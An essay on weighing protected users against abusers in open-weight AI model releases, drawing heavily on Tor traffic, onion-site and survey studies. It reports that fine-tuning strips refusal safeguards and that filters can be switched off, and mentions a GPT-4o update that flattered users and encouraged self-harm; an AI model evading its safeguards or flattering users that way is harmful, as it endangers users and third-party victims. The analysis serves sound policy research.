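# Weighing Protected Users Against Abusers in Open AI Model Releases

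## What an open release is and why its users must be weighed against its abusers

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through an app or a paid connection. An open release gives researchers, small firms and private individuals a tool they could never have afforded to build, but it also gives that tool to people who mean to hurt others. After the release, the developer can't serve the first group without also serving the second. Whoever decides on the release therefore has to weigh the two groups against each other beforehand and make a single decision that covers everyone.

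### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A model's weights are numbers, usually billions of them, stored in an ordinary file. Training adjusts them until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these two open-weight language models has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 65 gigabytes. Training it took 2.1 million hours on high-end graphics processors, but copying it takes only as long as downloading the file. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

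With hosted access, the file stays on the developer's servers. A user types a request, the model processes it there, and only the answer comes back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples to adjust its weights for a new task, such as drafting contracts or writing in a language the developer neglected. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, and someone who has the weights can do it at home on any examples they choose.

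The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, sorts access to AI models into seven levels, from models that no outsider can use to releases that include the training data and code without restrictions. Most models called "open source" are two levels below the most open, because their developers publish the weights and withhold the rest.

Not everyone who can download a model can run it, though. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, on one's own hardware takes at least eight graphics processors at roughly $25,000 each, before the cost of servers. That price is too high for amateur researchers and petty criminals, although both can rent a machine by the hour. It also affects who is likely to abuse the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026),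 in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect these abusers to be mostly well-resourced.

### What the developer gives up

A hosted model usually runs behind filters, which are separate programs that read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. A developer that publishes the model's weights loses control of these filters first. It can publish them along with the model, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

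A developer loses the ability to monitor and block users as soon as it releases a model openly. A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, notice when one spends a week rephrasing the same forbidden question, and close that customer's account. After an open release, people can run the model on machines the developer cannot see, and they need no account with the developer. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, add that the developer can no longer trace misuse to its source or ensure that the model's output carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies AI-made text or pictures.

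Developers build some protection into the weights by training their models to refuse certain requests, but fine-tuning can remove those refusals. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make the process tedious. People have already posted thousands of text models altered to remove their safeguards. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened the safeguards by accident.

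One partial exception is that teaching a model knowledge it never acquired is harder than removing a refusal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, taking harmful material out of the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. The method seems to work best for whole fields of science. Casper and colleagues find it much less durable against simpler tendencies such as toxic language, and they leave open whether it can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computer systems.

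A developer also cannot recall an open model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which by early 2026 was being downloaded more than three million times a month from a single website, by Casper and colleagues' count. On the day of release, OpenAI acknowledged that attackers could retrain the models for harm and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access. Websites that distribute models can take a page down, which stops many casual abusers, but anyone who kept a copy can still share it in any country. For that reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest. Similarly, a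 developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are out. This is a real argument for waiting, since a developer who waits keeps both options, but the people who would have used the model go without it in the meantime. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a statement by Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its own models' weights, proposes intermediate stages: monitored access, hosted fine-tuning, and early use by vetted defenders. Each stage can supply evidence for the next, but the final release is still irreversible.

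A developer that hosts its model has imperfect control over how people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that people who try to get around the safeguards of AI models still succeed at a high rate. A host can see what its customers ask for, but that is often a poor guide to what they do with the answers. Even so, a host can refuse one person and serve another, and the developer gives up that ability when it publishes the model.

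### The four parties and what a decision needs to know

A protected user is a legitimate user whom an open model shields or serves. One example is a rural doctor who runs a model on her office computer to turn her dictation into patient notes. Her internet connection is bad and the notes are confidential, so it helps her that the model works offline and sends nothing to another company. The term also covers people in far greater need, such as a dissident who is afraid to ask a question on a hosted service that might keep a record of it.

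A schoolboy who feeds a classmate's photograph into an altered image model to make a nude picture of her is an abuser, someone who uses the tool to harm other people. Solaiman and colleagues report that people have used apps built on image models in this way, with minors among both the users and the targets. The girl is a third-party victim. She may never have used an AI model, nobody asked her about the release, and she may get nothing from it.

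The developer is the fourth party and the only one that decides whether to release the model. It can gain customers, reputation and free help in finding faults. It bears only part of the possible harm, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes of AI developers in general. When someone else has altered the model, it is unclear who should be held responsible for the result.

Open releases can also benefit people who don't use the models themselves. The doctor's patients gain if she looks at them instead of at her keyboard. Independent researchers used the weights of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, for safety studies that might benefit people who have never heard of it. An account that includes the schoolgirl but leaves these people out is biased against open release.

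Weighing an open model's users against its abusers requires knowing how many people use it legitimately and how many use it to harm. The share of abusers settles very little by itself, because a doctor may save half an hour a day while a swindler may ruin fifty families. The decision also depends on the size of each gain and each harm, and on how many victims each abuser reaches. Averages can mislead if a handful of abusers do most of the damage, because the harm done by a typical abuser is then a poor guide to the total.

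An assessment of a release should count only the good and harm that would not have happened anyway. The doctor could have gone on typing, and the boy might have managed with an ordinary photo editor. A release's marginal benefit is the good it adds beyond what people could get without it, and its marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what abusers could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) focuses on marginal risk. One of its examples is a model that gives out biological information anyone can read on Wikipedia. Releasing that model adds no marginal risk, however alarming its answer looks. But if developers apply this test to one release at a time, they can miss a large increase in risk that builds up through many small ones.

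The last quantity is the harm weight, the number by which a unit of harm is multiplied before it is compared with a unit of benefit. At a weight of one, the two count equally. At a weight of ten, a release must do ten units of good to make up for one unit of harm. No survey or experiment can supply this number, because it is a moral judgement about whether hurting someone is worse than failing to help someone else by the same amount, and about how far a developer is responsible for harm that it only made easier. Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the release because one weighs harm at one and the other at ten.

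### Privacy tools as a comparison

Hardly anyone has quantified all of this for AI models, so it helps to look at an older technology with the same structure. Privacy tools are the obvious candidate, and the best known is Tor, a free network that volunteers run to hide who is talking to whom on the internet. Tor wraps a request in layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of computers called relays, usually three. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the data next, so it has just that address and the one the data came from. When someone visits an ordinary website, the last relay passes the request to the open internet, and the site receives that relay's address instead of the visitor's. Traffic to an onion service, a site reachable only through Tor, stays inside the network, which hides the site's location as well as the visitor's.

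Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI researchers can learn about openness from computer security. They find "limited parallels" between worries about AI misuse and the long dispute over Tor and encrypted messaging. They report that security researchers overwhelmingly favoured developing such tools, both because the function criminals exploit also protects dissidents, journalists and victims, and because people have to study a technology to understand and reduce its harms. Hall and colleagues rightly add that the judgement depends on context. The consensus they describe is among specialists who build and study these tools. It is good evidence that open AI releases pose a similar problem, but much weaker evidence that the benefits outweighed the harms, even for Tor.

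Weighing protected users against abusers requires measurements, and Tor is unusually helpful because researchers have spent years counting its traffic, websites and searches. Tor's designers also face a dilemma familiar to open-weight developers, because any tool they built to identify someone buying stolen card numbers would also identify a dissident. The AI developer has the alternative of keeping the model hosted. That may be a tolerable substitute for the country doctor, but not for anyone who uses an open model solely so that no company can watch.

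Tor and open models also differ in how they help abusers. Tor hides its users but doesn't teach them anything or do their work for them, so a thief who uses it must already be competent. An open model can supply the competence by writing the program or making the picture. It also offers some concealment, since nobody else sees what happens on a private computer. The question of what abusers would have done anyway is therefore mostly about crimes that fear of discovery would have prevented in Tor's case, and crimes that lack of skill or time would have prevented in a model's case, so it has to be answered separately for each.

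A larger difficulty is how bad the worst case can get. Hall and colleagues concede in a footnote that the fear of a threat to human existence from widely available AI has no counterpart in security. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic warned that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while a defence against it would take years even if all went well. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, but in the same statement it opposes banning open models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. It also treats the claim about biology as something for testing to settle. Thinking Machines Lab, which has the opposite commercial interest, is unsure whether open models favour attackers or defenders, since a defender can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses first. If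 the pessimists are even partly right, a head count like those in the Tor studies could miss most of what matters, because it would count a person planning an epidemic as one abuser, the same as the schoolboy.

Users of open models are also harder to count than users of Tor. Tor's traffic passes through shared relays, so a researcher who runs some of them can gather totals without identifying anyone. A model running on a laptop sends nothing to anyone, which Casper and colleagues list among the reasons why cost-benefit analysis of open-weight models is so difficult. Even a figure like three million downloads a month is a poor measure of use, because one company may download the same file for a hundred servers, and a single download may serve a hundred thousand customers or sit unused on a disk.

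## Traffic, website and search measurements of Tor

Published estimates of abuse on Tor range from about 2% to more than 80%, mostly because the studies counted different things. One counted users, another counted requests for websites, and others counted the websites themselves or the searches people typed. None could count abusers directly, because Tor is designed to stop anyone from seeing who visits what.

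Even the number of Tor users is an estimate. Tor software regularly requests information about the network's relays, and a copy that runs all day makes about 15 requests. The Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains the network, assumes in *Tor Metrics* that the average is 10 a day and divides the total by 10. This gives the average number of users online at one time, but the Tor Project can't say how many different people that is. In 2018 Mani and colleagues used tools that keep any individual's activity out of the results and estimated about eight million users a day, four times as many as researchers had believed. A 5% share of users would be 100,000 people by the old estimate and 400,000 by the new one.

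### Users who visit onion services

Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, came closest to counting people. For most of 2019, they collected data from entry relays, the first computers in Tor's chains. An entry relay receives the user's internet address, which reveals the country, but it doesn't learn which site the user visits. They could therefore sort users only by whether they connected to onion services or to ordinary websites. They treated a visit to an onion service as a sign of probable illicit use and ordinary browsing as a sign of probable good use.

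On an average day in an average country, 6.7% of Tor users connected to onion services. The share was 7.8% in countries rated free by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, 6.7% in partly free countries and 4.8% in countries that are not free. The difference is modest, and in all three groups more than nine in ten users were visiting the ordinary web.

A country-day is one country on one day, so an average over country-days gives a small country as much weight as a large one. If one country has 100 Tor users, 12% of whom visit onion services, and another has 100,000, 5% of whom do, the average of the two countries is 8.5%, but the share of all their users is barely above 5%. The weighting matters here because *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* (Lindner, 2020) describes a cluster of small, mostly free countries, including New Zealand and Liechtenstein,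 that have few Tor users but an unusually high share who visit onion services. The countries with the most users include the United States and Germany, where that share is somewhat high, and Iran, Russia and China, where it is low, so the share of all Tor users worldwide who visit onion services could be above or below 6.7%.

According to ScienceAlert's *Only a small fraction of the dark web*, the Tor Project's executive director, Isabela Bagueros, objected that the researchers had classed all onion traffic as illicit and all ordinary browsing as licit. She pointed out that many popular websites, including Facebook, offer an onion service to protect their visitors' privacy or get around censorship.

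Her complaint is a little unfair, because the paper refers to "putatively" good and bad use and to services that people use disproportionately for illicit purposes. Lindner says the researchers took great pains to acknowledge that some onion sites are harmless and some ordinary websites are not. He isn't much troubled by adults who buy marijuana through Tor, though he would rather they could buy it legally. But he thinks one would have to be "willfully naïve" to deny that most onion traffic goes to content that is bad for society. Still, these caveats don't change the 6.7% figure, which counts a person who opens Facebook's onion service in the same way as a person who buys stolen passwords.

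It is possible to see how much this matters with a little algebra. Let *q* be the fraction of onion visitors who are abusers, and *r* the fraction of abusers among everyone else on Tor. The abuser share of all users is then

0.067*q* + 0.933*r*.

Jardine and colleagues' proxy amounts to setting *q* at 1 and *r* at 0, which gives 6.7%. If a quarter of onion visitors are harmless (*q* = 0.75), the share falls to 5.0%. If, in addition, 5% of the people who reach ordinary websites through Tor do so to harass someone or break into accounts (*r* = 0.05), the total rises by 4.7 points to 9.7%. Most of the argument between the Tor Project and Jardine and colleagues has been about *q*, because people associate onion services with crime. But *r* adds more uncertainty to the total, because it applies to fourteen times as many users and can't be measured from an entry relay.

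The comparison between countries is more reliable than the 6.7% figure, because an error that affects all countries equally doesn't change their order. The comparison would be unreliable if people in repressive countries visited onion services for very different reasons from people elsewhere. But then the onion visits in those countries would probably include more dissidents and fewer abusers, and the true gap would be wider than measured.

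### Requests for onion sites

Lindner's confidence about where onion traffic goes comes from earlier studies. The best known, *The Tor Dark Net* (Owen and Savage, 2015), is the source of the 80% figure. It used the way Tor software finds an onion service. The service has no public internet address, so it leaves a file of contact instructions with six relays in a shared directory and moves the file to different relays every day. A visitor's software works out which relays hold the file and asks one of them for a copy. Whoever runs that relay can count the requests but can't tell who is making them.

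Owen and Savage ran 40 of the directory's roughly 3,000 relays for six months. They saw only a small random part of the directory each day, but because the files kept moving, they eventually saw all of it many times. They recorded 80,000 onion addresses, of which about 45,000 existed on a typical day. Near the end, they spent a month visiting the sites with a program that downloaded only text, then sorted the sites by hand.

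About 2% of the sites had titles that indicated sexual abuse, typically of children, and those sites drew more than 80% of the requests. Drug sites were the largest category by a small margin, but the best-known drug market received about 8,000 requests a day, compared with about 168,000 for the busiest child abuse site.

Owen had presented the work at a conference in December 2014, and press reports of it differed. SC Media, a security news outlet, wrote that nearly 80% of Tor's traffic went to child abuse sites, and a few lines later that these sites received 83% of visits once the researchers had excluded botnets. The 83% and the published paper's "more than 80%" are the same finding. The claim about Tor's traffic as a whole is wrong, because the study covered only onion services. Roger Dingledine (2014), in *Tor: 80 percent of ??? percent of 1-2 percent abusive*, estimated that onion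 services made up 1.5% of all Tor traffic. Nobody disputed this figure, though Dingledine, as one of Tor's designers, had reason to want a low one.

The botnets deserve more attention than they got. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that regularly contact a server for instructions, and some of these servers were onion services. Four dead addresses that had belonged to one botnet still drew nearly two million requests a day together, about twelve times as many as the busiest child abuse site. Leaving botnets out makes sense if the question is what people do, but the 80% then covers only requests for onion services that still existed, offered a website, and that Owen and Savage's program could access.

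Dingledine's main objection was that the relays had been counting requests for months before the researchers looked at the sites, and by then most of the sites were gone. If child abuse sites lasted longer than others, they would be overrepresented among the survivors. If half of all requests had gone to sites that vanished before the scan, the 80% would apply only to the other half, and the share for all requests could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Owen and Savage scanned late on purpose, because scanning throughout would have filled the sample with short-lived sites that were never online at the same time. That is a good defence of the 2%, which is meant as a snapshot, but a weaker defence of the 80%.

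In *Some thoughts on Hidden Services*, Nick Mathewson (2014), another of Tor's designers, made a different and better objection. Tor software keeps a copy of the contact file for a while after fetching it, so someone who spends hours at one onion site makes about one request, while someone who spends one second at each of 100 sites makes about 100. Counting requests therefore gives extra weight to people who move quickly from site to site.

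He illustrated this with 10 conspiracy theorists, 100 buyers of Cuban cigars and 1,000 people who chat online. The theorists visit several dozen sites a day, the cigar buyers make two purchases a month, and the chatters log in daily. If "several dozen" means 36 and each purchase or login counts as one request, the theorists make 10,800 requests in a month, the cigar buyers 200 and the chatters 30,000. The theorists make 26% of the requests, although they are less than 1% of the people. The cigar buyers, who outnumber them ten to one, make about 0.5%.

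The same reasoning can be turned on the 80%. Let *p* be the fraction of onion visitors who go to child abuse sites, and suppose that each of them makes *k* times as many requests as any other visitor. Their share of requests is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.8 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 4 / (*k* + 4).

If visitors to child abuse sites make as many requests each as other visitors, they are 80% of onion visitors. If they make ten times as many, they are 29%, and if they make 36 times as many, like the conspiracy theorists, they are 10%. Mathewson had no data on *k*. His reply shows that 80% of requests need not mean 80% of people, but it doesn't show that the true share is low.

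Owen and Savage had said much the same in their paper. They described their count as "somewhere between visits and visitors" and warned readers to be extremely cautious about converting it into users. They also noted that the count could be too low, because some people reach onion sites through gateways on the ordinary web, and a gateway may make a single request on behalf of many visitors. They thought it unlikely that police scanners had inflated the count, because a scanner would usually make only one request per site per day and the number of police forces is limited.

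### Failed lookups and automated visitors

Mathewson also suspected that a very large number of the requests didn't come from humans. Later evidence supports him. Mani and colleagues found in 2018 that about 90% of lookups for onion addresses were invalid, which is too many to blame on mistyped addresses and dead links. Most probably came from programs, such as hijacked computers trying to contact a server that the police had shut down, or crawlers working through an old list. According to Mathewson, a fault in older versions of Tor made this worse by sending many extra requests to any unreliable site.

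If 900 of 1,000 lookups fail and 80 of the remaining 100 are for child abuse sites, those sites receive 80% of the successful lookups and 8% of all lookups. Owen and Savage had already excluded addresses where they found nothing, so the failure rate doesn't reduce their figure from 80% to 8%. But it does weaken the assumption that each lookup represents a person. If programs make most of the failed lookups, they probably make many of the successful ones too, and no one knows whether they look up the same mix of sites as people do.

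Höller and Mayrhofer (2025) ran 50 directory relays throughout 2024 for *Evaluating Onion Address Collection Methods* and recorded 704 million lookups, of which 214 million succeeded. The failure rate of about 70% was lower than in 2018 but still very high.

Höller and Mayrhofer could not repeat Owen and Savage's method because, since 2021, Tor has supported only a newer kind of onion address, which stays hidden even from the relays that hold the contact files. A relay sees only a scrambled key that keeps changing. A researcher who knows an address can calculate which keys it would have used and search the records for them, but cannot work out an unknown address from a key. Höller and Mayrhofer therefore gathered 482,614 addresses from public sources and matched them against their records. The matches covered 66% of the successful lookups. The other 34% went to services that the researchers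 couldn't identify.

Any study that starts from public addresses will find a larger share of drug markets than of dissident groups, because markets advertise their addresses as widely as they can, while dissidents share theirs privately. Some messaging programs also run on onion services that nobody lists. This makes protected users the hardest to count.

Some of the addresses the researchers identified were plainly not criminal. Computers that help run Bitcoin received about 13% of successful lookups, and 489 services with publicly registered security certificates received almost 12%. The paper argues that owners who can get such a certificate don't need anonymity to escape prosecution. It suggests that almost 25% of onion use is therefore not illegal, but adds that the argument needs more work. The figure is best read as a minimum, since the other 75% includes everything the researchers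 couldn't identify. It doesn't show that 25% of use comes from protected users, because much of that traffic is between Bitcoin computers and doesn't make dissidents safer.

Paju, Abdullah and Nurmi (2026), in *Measuring onion website discovery and Tor users' interests with honeypots*, separated people from programs by putting a puzzle that few programs can solve at the entrance to decoy onion sites. They set up the sites in March and April 2025. The sites received 219,173 visits, and visitors solved the puzzle 17,056 times, or in about 8% of visits. Some of the rest were surely people who lost interest. But 27,072 of the visits came from links that the team had posted on two text-sharing websites, and only two of those visits led to a solved puzzle, so almost all of them came from machines. Counting visits without the puzzle would have greatly overstated the number of human visitors.

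### The share of websites

Counting websites avoids the problem of automated visitors but doesn't show how many people use each site. Nurmi, Paju and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, collected pages from 176,683 onion addresses between 2018 and 2023. For each year they sampled 10,000 addresses, removed duplicates, and looked for sites that shared child sexual abuse material. They used two automatic methods and also read the text of 1,000 sites a year themselves. Depending on the method, 16% to 24% of the sites shared such material in 2023, and about a fifth did over the whole period.

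That is ten times Owen and Savage's 2%. The share may have grown in the meantime, but that can't explain the whole gap, because Nurmi and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis that had already found the material on 17.6% of 1,171 onion services. Definitions account for some of the gap. Owen and Savage relied heavily on titles, and when they couldn't tell whether a site offered abuse material or legal pornography, they filed it under pornography. Nurmi and colleagues read more of the text and had trained a program to tell the two apart. The lists of sites also differed. Owen and Savage got theirs from Tor's own directory, which included services that nobody had advertised. Nurmi and colleagues used crawlers, which follow links from site to site and so find only services that someone has linked to.

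Copied sites also make it difficult to measure what Tor hosts. Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela, Pastrana Portillo and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Snorkeling in dark waters*, crawled Tor for eight months, reached 24,911 sites, and found that 83% were copies of other sites in the collection. Two sites had more than 1,100 copies each. The more copied one and its 1,203 duplicates would make up nearly 5% of all the sites, although it is only one of about 4,000 distinct ones. Counting every copy would therefore overstate the share of drug sites if that site sold drugs, or the share of charitable sites if it belonged to a charity. Owners copy their own sites for convenience, and scammers copy other people's sites to steal from those sites' customers.

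Nurmi and colleagues kept only one address from each set with identical content, so exact copies don't inflate their one-fifth figure. It may still include near-copies. In the 2025 crawl, 46% of the copies differed slightly from the original, for example in a payment address or a line of code.

The same crawl shows how much the results depend on where a crawler starts. Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela and colleagues classified 74.4% of their distinct sites as related to cybercrime. But they say they were looking for cybercrime, and they chose their starting points by entering common words from the discussion titles of underground forums into Tor search engines, so the 74.4% does not measure the criminal share of onion sites. They also found 159 sites connected with child abuse material, at most about 4% of the distinct sites. This is closer to Owen and Savage's 2% than to a fifth, although a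 crawl aimed at hackers and drug dealers may well have missed most other such sites.

There is probably no true percentage of onion sites for these studies to converge on, because a site with three pages and no visitors counts as much as one with hundreds of thousands of users, and anyone can add a thousand sites in an afternoon. The 2013 analysis concluded from its 17.6% that people should stop supporting the development of onion services, but a share of websites is weak evidence for that conclusion.

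### The share of searches

Nurmi and colleagues also studied the records of a Tor search engine, grouping consecutive queries by the same user into sessions. In 12,270,042 of the 110,133,715 sessions (11.1%), users explicitly sought child sexual abuse material.

A search is better evidence of intent than a visit, since people can stumble on a site but rarely type such a request by accident. Counting searches can still overcount people, because one person may search every night for a year. It can also miss people, because those who already know where to find the material have no reason to search for it, and this search engine blocks it from the results, which gives regular users a motive to go elsewhere. Nobody has measured the net effect of these errors. The 11.1% also leaves out everyone who uses Tor only to reach ordinary websites, who are the great majority of Tor users.

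The decoy sites give some idea of what people do when they haven't searched for anything of the kind. Paju and colleagues inserted links at random into the results of the same search engine, all with the same bland description. Visitors learned a site's supposed subject only after solving the puzzle. Seven of the themes were criminal, and one forum had no stated subject. Visitors solved about 2,100 puzzles for each theme, so the themes can be compared fairly. They then made 6,648 attempts to register or log in, including 2,504 (almost 38%) at the forum that appeared to offer child abuse material and 228 at the drug forum.

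That is a disturbing result, and chance can't explain it. But the 38% is a share of log-in attempts on a menu that consisted almost entirely of crimes, with no newspaper or chat service to choose instead. Some of the interest was also idle or habitual, because there were 33 attempts to enter the forum with no subject for every 100 solved puzzles. The child abuse forum had 116 attempts per 100 solved puzzles, which means that some visitors tried repeatedly. This is a little evidence for Mathewson's guess that such users generate more events per person than others do, though it comes from one site and doesn't show how many sites they visit.

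Paju and colleagues think visitors to their decoys may have been less experienced than average, since seasoned offenders and serious drug buyers already know where to go. If so, the decoys measured newcomers' curiosity better than regular customers' habits.

Nurmi and colleagues accuse their own field of ignoring child abuse material on Tor. They quote a 2022 report to the US Congress that calls the ethical failure of computer scientists in this matter "vast". According to that report, dozens of papers on Tor and similar networks appeared at the leading security and privacy conferences over a decade, and virtually none mentioned the harm to children. The conferences require authors to discuss harms but don't strictly enforce this. Nurmi and colleagues add that several respondents in a 2018 survey of 517 Tor users brought up child abuse material, but the paper that reported the survey did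 not address it. They also cite a 2019 paper that claimed to evaluate Tor's content exhaustively but didn't mention the material.

The accusation has some force, even though Nurmi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers outside the leading conferences did study the problem. It also bears on the consensus Hall and colleagues reported among security specialists, who overwhelmingly favoured developing tools like Tor. If specialists rarely wrote about the worst use of a tool, readers can't tell from their papers whether they weighed that use and judged the benefits greater, or didn't weigh it at all.

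### Five percentages for one network

The studies took place in different years, but their figures could all be true on the same day. In an invented example, a network has 10,000 users, of whom 670 visit onion services. Of those 670, 67 are looking for child abuse material, and each opens 36 sites that offer it. The other 603 each open one harmless site. The network has 2,000 onion sites, and 40 of them offer the material. A crawler that follows links and discards duplicates finds 200 sites, including all 40, because the operators of those 40 want visitors. That day, people run 900 search sessions, 100 of them for the material.

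This network produces every percentage in the table below, and 0.67% of its users are looking for child abuse material. If each of the 670 onion visitors instead opened a single site, and 536 of them chose one that offers the material, the five percentages would stay the same, but the share of users looking for it would be 5.4%, eight times as high. The percentages therefore can't be used to distinguish the two networks, however precisely they are measured. They also don't cover people who use Tor to attack others on the ordinary web.

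| Published figure | What it is a share of | Source | In the invented network | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2% | Onion websites found through Tor's directory | Owen and Savage | 40 of 2,000 sites | Many sites vanished before the scan, and doubtful ones went under pornography |
| 6.7% | Tor users, averaged over countries and days, who visit any onion service | Jardine and colleagues | 670 of 10,000 users | Some onion visits are harmless, and some abusers use ordinary websites |
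| 11.1% | Sessions on one Tor search engine | Nurmi and colleagues | 100 of 900 sessions | One person can search many times, and experienced users may not search at all |
| About 20% | Distinct onion websites that a crawler can reach | Nurmi and colleagues | 40 of 200 sites | Crawlers miss sites that nobody links to |
| About 80% | Requests for onion websites that were still online and open to inspection | Owen and Savage | 2,412 of 3,015 requests | People who visit many sites, and programs, make more requests than others |

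## Surveys, interviews and country comparisons of people who use anonymity tools

Counts of onion sites and searches show something about the people who abuse Tor but almost nothing about the people it protects. Most software regularly sends usage data to its developers, but Tor Browser's privacy design and its users' wariness rule that out, as Micallef, Cartier and colleagues note in *ReporTor* (2026). Researchers therefore have to ask people why they use Tor, or guess from when and where they use it.

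### What users say about themselves

The Tor Project ran the largest survey, completed by more than 50,000 users of its browser. *The future of private browsing...according to Tor users!* (pavel, 2026) summarises the answers. The most common reason for using Tor was to avoid surveillance by an internet provider (53%), and half wanted to stop companies from profiting from their browsing. Avoiding government surveillance (47%) and getting around government censorship (44%) were nearly as common. More than one in five said their online activity could expose them to criminalisation or violence.

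People's reasons for using Tor differ greatly in strength. Someone who dislikes advertisements would lose little if Tor disappeared, while someone who could go to prison for a blog post might lose years of her life. Some philosophers would give her claim extra weight because she could lose so much.

The respondents were volunteers, so "one in five" can't be read as a share of all Tor users. If they answered honestly, though, at least 10,000 people believed they were in danger. That is few compared with the four million or more people who use Tor at any moment (arturom, 2026, *Tor is Powered by you*), but the true number who believe this could be many times higher. A drug dealer could also say truthfully that his online activity might expose him to criminalisation or violence.

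For *How Do Tor Users Interact With Onion Services?*, Winter, Dutkowska-Żuk and colleagues (2018) interviewed 17 users and analysed questionnaires from 517 others, after discarding 311 that were incomplete or careless. When asked why they used onion services, 71% chose extra anonymity, 62% extra security and 27% curiosity about the dark web. 47% said onion services were the only way to reach content they enjoyed.

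In the survey, "extra anonymity" could mean safety from the secret police or from Facebook. The interviews are more informative. The 17 interviewees included human rights activists, lawyers and journalists. One worked on a site where people could upload leaked documents, and another used an onion service to keep academic reviewers anonymous. The survey is a poor guide to abuse, since only one of its 517 respondents admitted even to pirating e-books.

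Winter and colleagues found their respondents mainly through the Tor Project's blog and Twitter account, a Princeton blog and Reddit. About 85% were men, seven in ten were under 36, and most rated their knowledge of online privacy as high or expert. The questionnaire was in English, so it was unlikely to reach someone like a shopkeeper in Tehran who used Tor to read foreign news. Winter and colleagues warn that some people may have valued their privacy too much to take part. This probably applies most to people in serious danger, who risk the most by describing their habits to a stranger.

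### Repression and Tor use across countries

National totals of Tor use include people who would never answer a survey. Jardine's *Tor, what is it good for?* (2016) compares Tor use in 157 countries from 2011 to 2013. He measured repression as the sum of Freedom House's scores for political rights and civil liberties, which ranges from 2 (Canada) to 14 (Uzbekistan). He measured Tor use per 100,000 internet users per year, so one person could be counted many times.

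He also distinguished between people who connect through publicly listed relays, which a government can block, and people who use bridges, which are entry points that the Tor Project keeps off the public list. Most people use the listed relays.

Jardine included a squared term in his regression, which allows use to fall and then rise as repression increases. With *R* as the repression score and no other factors included, his estimates are

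bridge use = 283 − 75.0*R* + 5.26*R*²

relay use = 41,468 − 7,086*R* + 374*R*².

Bridge use and relay use both follow U-shaped curves. Bridge use falls from 154 in the freest countries to 16 near a score of 7, then rises to 264 in the most repressive countries. Relay use falls from about 28,800 in the freest countries to 7,900 near a score of 9.5, then rises to 15,600 in the most repressive ones. People in the freest countries used relays almost twice as much as people in the most repressive countries. Bridges, which matter mainly where a government blocks Tor, were used most in the most repressive countries.

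Jardine repeated the analysis with different combinations of wealth, education, internet access and other factors. The upturn for bridges was statistically significant in all eight versions, though in two only at the lenient 10% level. For relays and total use, it was not significant even at that level in six of the sixteen versions. Repression alone explained only about 5% of the variation in bridge use and 12% of the variation in relay use.

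His explanation is that people use Tor when they need it or when they have the opportunity. Repression increases what people gain by hiding, but it also makes Tor harder and riskier to use. In very repressive countries, many people need Tor enough to accept the risk. Few people in very free countries need it, but anyone can install it out of curiosity, on principle or to buy drugs.

This doesn't produce a U by itself. If need rose steadily and opportunity fell steadily at the same rate, their sum would be the same everywhere. A U requires both to be fairly low in the middle, which Jardine assumes. He had no direct measure of either, so his data fit the explanation but don't really test it.

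In *Seeking Anonymity on the Internet*, Chen, Jardine and colleagues (2022) found some evidence, in another set of country data, that people in less free countries often searched for Tor to get around censorship, while people in freer countries used it for dark web activities. This fits the finding that a smaller share of Tor users visit onion services in unfree countries than in free ones. Jardine infers that Tor's benefits are probably concentrated in repressive countries and its harms in liberal ones. If so, a politician in a liberal country who looks only at local effects will see most of the harm but little of the benefit.

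Country data can't show why people use Tor. The many Tor users in a repressive country may be dissidents, smugglers, or people who want to watch blocked football matches.

### Protests and internet shutdowns

Day-to-day changes within a country are better evidence of political motives, because wealth and education hardly change overnight. In *Protest and digital adaptation*, Strauch and Weidmann (2022) combined daily figures on Tor use in autocracies between September 2011 and December 2018 with newspaper reports of anti-government protests. This gave them almost 180,000 observations, each covering one country on one day. They tested whether Tor use rose the day after a protest, allowing for the previous day's use, the day of the week, and differences between countries and years.

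They report a rise of 0.5% after a day with any protest and 1.3% after a day with several. A single protest had no detectable effect. These percentages may be too low because, according to a footnote, the analysis used base-10 logarithms, which would make the published coefficients of 0.005 and 0.013 equal to rises of about 1.2% and 3%. Even a 3% rise is modest. It would be 12,000 people on Russia's busiest days, when nearly 400,000 people used Tor, and at most about 20 in Cuba, where the number never exceeded 650.

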